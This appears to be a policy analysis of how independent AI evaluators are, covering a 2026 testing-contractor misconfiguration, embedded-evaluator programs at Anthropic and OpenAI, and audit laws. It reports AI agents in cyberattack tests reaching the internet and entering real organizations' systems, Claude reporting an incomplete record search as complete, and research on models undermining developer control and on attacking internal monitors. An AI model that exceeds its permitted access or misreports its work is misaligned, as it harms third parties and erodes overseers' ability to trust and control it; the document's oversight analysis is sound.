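| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organizations | Anthropic |
| July 29 | Irregular notifies OpenAI | OpenAI |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its account | Anthropic |
| August 4 and 5 | OpenAI and Meta confirm incidents of their own | OpenAI; Willison |
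| September 9 | Anthropic reports the January incident | Mynavi News |
| September 18 | Google confirms the May incidents | Hindustan Times |

For about six months, neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed that models in these tests could reach the internet. Anthropic found out because OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted it to look. Two of the three organizations whose systems Claude had entered had not noticed the access, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

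Irregular told OpenAI within two days of finding out, and mentioned that the same environment had caused incidents at other developers. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that, according to an Irregular spokesperson, the company told every affected developer in late July. If Google first learned of its incidents then, about two months had passed since they happened.

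The public waited longer to learn whether other clients were affected. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that an Irregular spokesperson, asked on August 7 whether the problem had affected any clients besides the three already known, would not "go into further details." Google confirmed its incidents six weeks later and said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended.

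Irregular says it waited to publish its own account until after its clients had made their statements, out of respect for them. That is normal for a contractor with confidential clients, but it meant that each client decided when outsiders could learn of a fault they all shared.

### Who was responsible for the boundary

Irregular built the test environment, and both Meta and OpenAI traced the problem to a misconfiguration there. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, largely accepted this. He told Globes that a single operating environment runs under many settings and one configuration error in it let models reach the internet.

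Anthropic described the cause as a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that there was no internet access, and neither company knew this was false. Nevo attributed one of the incidents partly to instructions that Anthropic gave the model and that Irregular could not see.

These explanations are compatible. Anthropic wrote the instructions without knowing how the network was set up, and Irregular set up the network without seeing the instructions. Only someone who compared the instructions with the network setup would have found the contradiction. In their public accounts, neither company says whose job that was. The rule on internet access also varied from test to test, because Irregular sometimes allows controlled access to make a scenario realistic.

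The companies also give different accounts of how many scenarios were involved. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the fault to a single scenario, in which a made-up company had the same name as a real website. Irregular's engineers had checked the name but missed the site, which was not widely known. Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios.

Lahav's description of one error in a shared environment could explain both accounts. If the fault was in the environment, withdrawing one scenario would leave the others exposed. Irregular says it fixed the underlying problem before Anthropic's announcement.

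### Why the checks missed it

Anthropic listed checks that either company could have done better: testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began, watching the logs as the tests ran, and reading more of the records afterward.

Reading records would have been the least likely of these to work. Irregular estimates that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations ended in an incident, and that those incidents usually came after hundreds of steps. A reviewer who read 1,000 records at random would therefore have had less than a 10% chance of seeing one. Automatic monitoring is also difficult because the records of a cyberattack test are full of permitted attacks, which ordinary security software flags too.

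Testing the boundary beforehand is much easier. A short program on each test machine could try to open an outside website and stop the test if the site loaded, without having to judge what the model was doing. If the path was open from the start, one such attempt would have found it.

Time pressure may have contributed to the error, though Irregular does not blame the schedule in its account. The firm typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a developer releases a model, which leaves little time to recheck its setup.

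Anthropic used AI agents to search its records for past incidents and accepted Claude's report that the search was complete, according to Mynavi News. The company blamed this on pressure to publish quickly. While gathering records that METR had requested, its staff discovered that the search had missed many of them, including those of the January incident. Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 test runs to some 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

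### What Irregular and its clients changed

Irregular disabled the affected test and reviewed its logs. It now plans to agree on each test's setup and assumptions with the client in writing, and to recheck made-up names before every run in case someone has registered them as websites. It is also expanding manual review and creating an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. That team will be useful, but in IEEE's terms it is only an internal checker. Irregular has also promised a white paper on running such tests safely.

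The clients mostly tightened their control over outside testers:

- Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks. On August 31 it announced stricter containment and monitoring, and new rules for outside testers, as ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes. Reuters reported that the outside tests had resumed, while Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* found no date in the announcement for lifting the pause.
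- OpenAI promised to review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards in outside tests, and how testers should report incidents.
- Google worked with Irregular on changes to its testing process, according to Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, whom Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes.

None of these measures would let a client find out whether a fault discovered next year had affected a test it bought this year. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes giving clients a contractual right to that information. The contractor would have to record the version and settings of the environment used in each test. With these records, Irregular could have identified the affected clients itself, without waiting for Anthropic to find an incident.

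In October 2026, the U.S. agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary advice for organizations that train or test advanced AI agents. It therefore applies to testing contractors as well as developers. The practices include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. To share information publicly, a contractor would have to agree with its clients beforehand on what it may disclose.

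### Suppliers of people and data

Developers also buy training data and human labor from outside firms. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the unauthorized access to an earlier breach at Mercor, which recruits people to produce training data. That breach followed one at LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting programs to AI models and allegedly had false security credentials from one of its suppliers. A fault could therefore reach Anthropic through firms it had never hired. This case is weaker evidence of a common cause than Irregular's because it documents harm to only one developer.

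### What a shared specialist is worth

Developers have good reasons to use the same specialist. Anthropic says outside partners provide an independent assessment and more varied tests than it could build alone. Globes estimates that without Irregular's environment, the large developers would need hundreds of security staff for manual testing. A specialist also sees more models than any one client does, and it can pass on a warning quickly, as Irregular did with OpenAI.

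To distinguish this benefit from the risk, suppose that each contractor has a 10% chance of leaving its network boundary open in a given year, and that an open boundary affects all its clients.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one developer is affected | Chance that all four are affected | Average number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers, four contractors | 34% | 0.01% | 0.4 |
| Four developers, one contractor | 10% | 10% | 0.4 |
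| Four developers, one contractor that errs half as often | 5% | 5% | 0.2 |

When several AI developers share a testing contractor, a year with a contractor error is less likely than if each hired its own, but an error affects all of them. Sharing reduces the average harm only if experience makes the contractor more careful. Irregular's experience did not prevent this error, though the error may make another one less likely.

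Four simultaneous failures can do more damage than four separate ones because developers lose their tests at the same time. This partly happened in the summer of 2026. While Irregular was repairing its environment, UK AISI paused its own riskiest cyberattack tests because of the incident it had reported in August. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute could resume most of its work only around the start of October. Both testers had worked with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

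AISI's incident also suggests that a shared tester can notice trouble much sooner. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began. Staff contained the activity within about an hour. The transfers may have been easier to spot than anything in Irregular's logs, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Irregular.

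Nevo told Globes that Irregular also helps developers train their models to be safer. Its knowledge of attacks should be useful for that, but the work makes Irregular somewhat less technically independent as a tester. If its staff help a developer prepare a model for certain attacks and then test it with similar ones, the model may do well because it was prepared for the test. Nevo did not say whether the same people do both jobs.

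He said that Irregular had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. The developers may think a firm that has just made this mistake is unlikely to repeat it, or they may have few alternatives.

The four clients could keep Irregular as their shared specialist without relying on its assurances if each tested the boundary itself. If each client had an independent 50% chance of noticing an open path, at least one would notice it 94% of the time, and Irregular could then warn the others. The figure would be much lower if the clients all used a test that Irregular wrote.

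## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Irregular tested its clients' models in its own environment. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some outside evaluators, known in the industry as embedded evaluators, work on their premises with access to internal systems and staff.

IEEE uses "embedded" for evaluators on the developer's own staff. Outside evaluators working inside an AI company are closer to what IEEE calls "integrated", which it rates lower on technical independence than on managerial and financial independence. By that standard, they may pick up some of the company's assumptions but should keep control of their work and budget.

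### What the companies promised

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in a September 12 essay urging the industry to slow down that Anthropic would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access." The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) quotes Amodei's pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the title's question with "No."

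Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

- No AI company owns or governs the evaluator or does other significant business with it, and no payment depends on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
- Each company brings in several organizations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
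- Evaluators can publish their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only on narrow grounds and within a time limit.
- The company does not retaliate, for instance by suing, and the evaluators can count on their funding even if their findings are unflattering.
- Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, except for sensitive customer and third-party data, and can talk to staff one-on-one.

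The signatories included staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all of which now evaluate Anthropic or OpenAI. They signed in a personal capacity, but they were helping to set the terms of their own work, so they had reason to ask for wide access and less reason to be strict about their own conflicts of interest. For example, the payment rule allows a flat fee, but a firm that hopes for another contract may still hesitate to embarrass its client. The condition on lasting funding therefore matters as much as the ban on payment for results.

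Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both initially sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA.

### METR at Anthropic

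Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

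The evaluators do not get access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a question requires them. The restriction on architecture could matter for safety because a new architecture might, for example, let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and METR might learn of the change only if Anthropic decided to explain it.

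METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This gives Anthropic a reason not to redact too much, though readers would have to trust METR's judgment that a redaction was unjustified.

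The rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, cannot see what the embedded team of six is doing. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. The separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also cuts the team off from useful advice. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. The embedded team can read what METR published about that work, but it cannot show him what it is seeing now and ask for his opinion.

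Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is building three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations, with whatever access Anthropic grants | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, subject to redactions | Nobody named |
| Highest | Roughly that of an employee | As at the middle level | METR |

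SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterward. Anthropic says new partners start with less access until they have shown that they can keep secrets and do the work. This is sensible, but it also means that a new partner needs Anthropic's permission to publish criticism of the company.

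The consulting firm Accenture and Faculty, an AI company it bought this year, are also at an early stage. They plan to red team models, assess whether models behave as intended, and test safeguards. If the same people do all of this work, one wrong assumption could affect all three checks, as it could if a single Claude model filled several roles.

Anthropic requires its evaluators not to depend on it financially, yet it pays Accenture directly for this first phase. Clubic reports that each of the two companies plans to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture is large enough not to need any one client, but the people who run this contract may need it to continue. Anthropic thinks the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work.

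### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It gave four organizations a task each instead of giving one team broad access.

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
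| Goodfire | Study models' internal activity during training, to find and fix faults | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

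Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists the questions they will investigate: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its own work, and most of what outsiders know about those limits comes from Apollo.

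OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect its intellectual property, but it agreed not to hide anything merely because it looks bad. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can then explain how the missing evidence affects it.

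The most unusual term bars Apollo from publishing what employees say in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. Apollo can look for a gap in the monitor's records and, if it finds one, publish the fact. If the records are unclear and OpenAI declines to confirm the account, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that affects its conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of public reports, but it works badly for facts that employees know but nobody wrote down. Several of Boeing's reviewers knew how slowly a test pilot had reacted to MCAS. Under a similar rule, an evaluator who heard this from them would have needed Boeing's confirmation or the simulator records to publish it.

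Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have access to a handful of models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and can read the models' written reasoning. OpenAI approves each person, screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides on any request for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI pays for the computing power but does not pay Transluce or its staff.

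The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a large gap, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. The public will learn only about released models, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. This gives the committee a report that the company's executives did not write.

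Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to that of an employee. In the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She considers such conversations important because employees "help you find your blind spots." If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors has access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another.

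Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed that fall, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) made a similar case and disclosed that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thought the four were good choices and was glad the program existed, but agreed that it did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary agreement Altman signed later in September, without mentioning the pledge.

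OpenAI replied that there is currently no standard for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila said the company expected to deepen the relationships over time, that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the list, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

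Raila is right that the industry has no agreed standard, but the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier. METR was already using AEF-1, a standard from the same group, in May, and Transluce will use it to describe its working conditions. OpenAI had a draft it could have followed or disputed point by point.

### The two programs compared

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
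|---|---|---|
| Technical independence | Conditional: its own analysts, working inside the company with its tools | Conditional: their own analysts, and in some cases their own tools |
| Managerial independence | Conditional: a broad remit, but Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement | Weaker: set tasks, and OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and chooses whom Apollo interviews |
| Financial independence | Strong: no payment, though METR gets free use of AI models | Mixed: METR and Transluce take no payment, while Goodfire's work mainly serves OpenAI |
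| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and employees |
| Publication | No veto; redactions only in categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can redact non-public information and must confirm what staff tell Apollo, unless Apollo can establish it independently |

Anthropic's terms are better in most rows. The difference in redactions is larger than it looks because almost everything an evaluator sees inside a company is non-public, so the wording in OpenAI's agreement with Transluce covers far more than a short list of categories would.

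OpenAI did better than Anthropic on variety of evaluators, which the Forum also asked for. Apollo and METR will both look for misbehavior that arises in training, so one may catch what the other overlooks. If each misses 30% of the problems, and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 9%. If they miss the same problems twice as often as that (a coincident-failure ratio of 2), both miss 18%, still well below the 30% that either would miss alone. At Anthropic, only METR has the highest level of access, so nobody with similar access can correct it.

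### METR at both companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both use METR as an outside evaluator, an overlap that neither company can remove alone. According to METR's *Updates*, in 2026 its staff tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and attacked both companies' internal monitoring in three-week exercises. If METR's methods miss a kind of problem, both companies will get a clean report on it.

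Working at both companies also helps METR recognize a fault at one when it has seen a similar one at the other. But the secrecy that makes its access acceptable limits this advantage. Irregular promptly warned OpenAI about the hole in its test environment, while a METR employee who learned of a comparable fault inside Anthropic might be unable to tell the METR team at OpenAI.

An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also a tempting target. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

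METR takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations. It is funded by donations and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it could lose Anthropic's goodwill without losing its income. But it would lose access to Anthropic's models, and an evaluator without access to companies' models would have much less to evaluate. According to METR's *Featured Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access to models and tokens (the units in which companies meter model use) for its evaluations, research and engineering.

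The free tokens also bring back the problem of the shared substrate. Outside evaluators have far more material than they can read, so they use AI to sort it. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and, according to Mother Jones, handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand." At Anthropic, evaluators would probably use Claude to sort records of Claude's behavior, since the company is unlikely to let anyone send those records to a rival's model. Both Anthropic and METR could then miss a habit that Claude does not flag as a problem.

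Critics worry more about evaluators' personal ties than about tools. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally have to step aside. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that METR is not truly independent of Anthropic because both have ties to the same AI safety movement.

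Social ties of this kind can unintentionally affect a report, since it is harder to write that a friend's work was careless. Few people understand how to test these models, and many of them know one another because they trained together or worked in the same places. A rule as strict as the accountants' might leave too few qualified evaluators.

People also move between evaluators and AI companies. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which, according to Longterm Wiki, was Paul Christiano's organization. Christiano later worked on AI for the U.S. government. The OpenAI Foundation has now appointed him to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's unredacted report. He will understand the report better than most directors would, but he may also be inclined to trust evaluators who think as he does. OpenAI's program provides for cool-off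 periods and disclosure of conflicts, which could slow the movement of staff but would do little about friendships or a shared outlook.

Goodfire has the closest commercial tie. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. He thinks its assignment looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI." Goodfire may do more than the others to make OpenAI's models safe, because it will help fix faults during training. But in IEEE's terms, a firm that helps build a system is a poor choice to check it. Anthropic may face a similar question about independence if its early talks with Hugging Face succeed, because Hugging Face now belongs to Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers.

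### The bank examiner comparison

Amodei and Anthropic both defend the idea by comparing it to bank supervision. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider can, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangers before they hurt the public. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect.

Bank examiners and METR's team have similar access and a similar reason for being there, but their authority differs. Examiners work for a regulator whose powers come from law. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and the regulator can order it to change what it does. Anthropic invited METR and can withdraw the invitation. Gyges makes the strongest form of this objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

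Large banks also get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice, as Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. A rough calculation supports him. If each of the six read 200 records a day for 250 working days, they would read 300,000 in a year. When Anthropic searched for security incidents in September, it had about 481 million records to search, roughly 1,600 times as many.

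METR can publish its findings, while U.S. bank regulators keep most of their examination findings confidential. Publication is the main source of pressure on a company with no on-site regulator, so METR's influence depends heavily on the redaction terms, much as a bank examiner's depends on legal powers. John Strand, who owns another security firm, thought companies rarely volunteer for this kind of scrutiny and hoped it would become standard.

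### The first findings

On November 5, METR published two reports on Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said they came from a project that was separate from the embedded team and had begun well before it arrived. The reports still show what an evaluator with deep access can find and how much of it the public may see.

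METR studied internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. METR also said that Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing the finding, which was unwelcome because the company's chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

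METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this project, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it announced for the embedded team. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they cannot judge whether METR interpreted the redacted evidence well, and METR acknowledged that much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation and that its own staff disagreed on some points.

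McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would hurt Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks. Both reasons may be sincere, but they support the same decision, so an outsider cannot tell how much Anthropic would have published if only safety were at stake. The best available substitute for publication is an evaluator whom the company trusts with the full evidence, provided the public trusts the evaluator too.

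The other document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), contains a direct disagreement with Anthropic. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR can dispute that analysis in public, but under the policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide how to respond.

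## How much independence safety standards and AI laws require

METR and Anthropic negotiated the terms on which METR works inside the company. By contrast, standards in older safety-critical industries set how independent a checker must be, based on how much harm a failure could do.

### From a colleague to another organization

IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard, covers electronic systems that protect people, such as a chemical plant's emergency shutdown system. Engineers assign each protective function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), based on how much it has to reduce the risk. When the plant needs it, a shutdown function may fail up to one time in ten at SIL 1, but no more than one time in 10,000 at SIL 4.

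Someone other than the designers then has to judge whether the system achieves its level, before the plant starts up and becomes dangerous. Intertek (2026), a product testing and certification company, explains that independence under the standard is a matter of degree. The table gives the rule from the 2010 edition, which Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* also cites.

| Who assesses | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
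|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Minimum | Minimum in familiar cases | Not enough | Not enough |
| Independent department | More than required | Minimum in harder cases | Minimum in familiar cases | Not enough |
| Independent organization | More than required | More than required | Minimum in harder cases | Minimum |

An independent person has no part in the work under assessment and no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organization has separate management and resources. A case is harder if the design or technology is new, the system is complex, or the designers have little experience with similar designs.

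A companion table applies the same steps to four grades of consequence, from minor injury to very many deaths. Assessors use it for work such as early hazard analysis, before anyone has assigned a SIL.

According to Omron, which makes industrial control equipment, a company can use one of its own units as the independent organization if the unit has the necessary skills and its management and resources are separate from those of the main development. A small company may need an outside firm even to supply an independent person.

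### Who reports to whom on the railways

EN 50128, the European standard for railway software until 2023, gave rules for individual jobs. The English text of one clause appears in *3章 软件管理与组织*, a Chinese book chapter on managing software projects. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, the preferred arrangement is:

- One person may write the requirements for a component, design it and program it, and reports to the project manager.
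- One person may integrate and test the component, and may report to the project manager or to the validator.
- The verifier may also report to either of them.
- The validator may not report to the project manager.

The validator must also state whether they agree with releasing the software. A railway supplier can therefore keep most of its checkers close to the project, as long as the validator is outside the project manager's control. The standard's successor, EN 50716, which the European standards body CENELEC published in 2023 as *Railway Applications*, also covers software development.

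### The European Union's code and its exceptions

The European Union's AI rules come closer than any others to requiring outsiders to test the models themselves. Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). They may also show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

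Companies that sign the code must have independent external evaluators test their models. The drafters discussed dropping this requirement but kept it in the final version, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company does not need outside evaluators if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

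The "similarly safe" exception depends partly on comparing benchmark scores, and the comparison model may well be the company's own previous one. If outside evaluators missed a weakness in that model because they never tested it in Icelandic, a successor with the same weakness could get the same scores and skip outside testing. The other exception excuses companies from outside testing when evaluators are scarce, which is also when companies get the least outside scrutiny.

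The law firm BCLP notes that the code also calls for companies to assign clear responsibility for overseeing serious risks and for assurance, which means checking that their risk management works. The European Commission could begin enforcing the AI Act against these developers on August 2, 2026. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Two California laws about auditors

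On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two laws about the people who audit AI companies. Neither requires a company to hire an auditor.

Under *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), a state agency must write criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations." These organizations must not depend on the companies they audit for their operations or management, and the companies must not control their conclusions. They may accept payment from the companies at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. The state can withdraw the designation over a conflict of interest.

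Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called the law a first-in-the-nation framework for outside assessments. A company's main incentive to get one is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case.

The second law, AB 1405 (CalMatters, 2026), has stricter and more detailed independence rules. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with state law must be on a public register. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, including any process or control they helped design or operate for the company. An employee who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months after leaving the company before auditing it. If an auditor breaks these rules, the state can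 remove them from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor can therefore apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends, and may write the report with that in mind.

The law might affect a contractor like Irregular, which helps developers make their models safer and also tests those models. Irregular could not audit a safeguard it had helped design. But a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks is probably not a "covered" audit unless a state law requires it, so Irregular could continue to do both kinds of work.

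### Illinois's annual audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire a third party to audit their compliance each year, starting in 2028. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls it the first U.S. law to require annual audits of this kind. New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026).

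The company pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The law does not explicitly bar auditors who helped build the system or the company's safety procedures, but it requires audits to be consistent with generally accepted auditing standards, which would probably rule them out.

Auditors may see unredacted documents, although the company can make them read on its premises and restrict their notes. They must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose any conflicts of interest. The company then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a developer with the minimum revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales.

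The auditor mainly checks whether the company has published and followed its own safety framework. In IEEE's terms, this is closer to verification than validation, so a company could pass every audit and still be exposed to a danger its framework left out.

### The White House accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers:

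- internal controls over models during training and use
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The signatories did not define "independent." The accord also does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

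The accord's brevity makes it easy to satisfy. The embedded-evaluator programs at OpenAI and Anthropic would both qualify, despite their different terms.

| Rule | Who counts as independent | Who pays | May the checker have helped build the system? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | A qualified evaluator from outside the company | Normally the company, which appoints the evaluator | "Independent" suggests not | Fines on the developer under the AI Act |
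| California SB 813 | An auditor the company neither manages nor controls | The company, at market rates that do not depend on the result | Depends on the agency's criteria | Loss of the state's designation |
| California AB 1405 | An auditor with no interest or relationship likely to impair its judgment | The company may pay a reasonable fee | No | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
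| Illinois SB 315 | A third party with no financial interest in the company, or the company in it | The company, without regard to the result | Not stated, but auditing standards probably forbid it | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, for the developer |
| White House accord | Not defined | Not stated | Not stated | None |

### Teams and tools inside the company

None of these rules requires an AI company to put its model trainers, safeguard developers and red teams under different managers. The EU code divides responsibilities among managers but lets the company decide how to organize its teams. In Illinois, auditors must assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry them out. An auditor could criticize an arrangement like OpenAI's, where one executive oversees both safety and research, on that basis but could not order a change.

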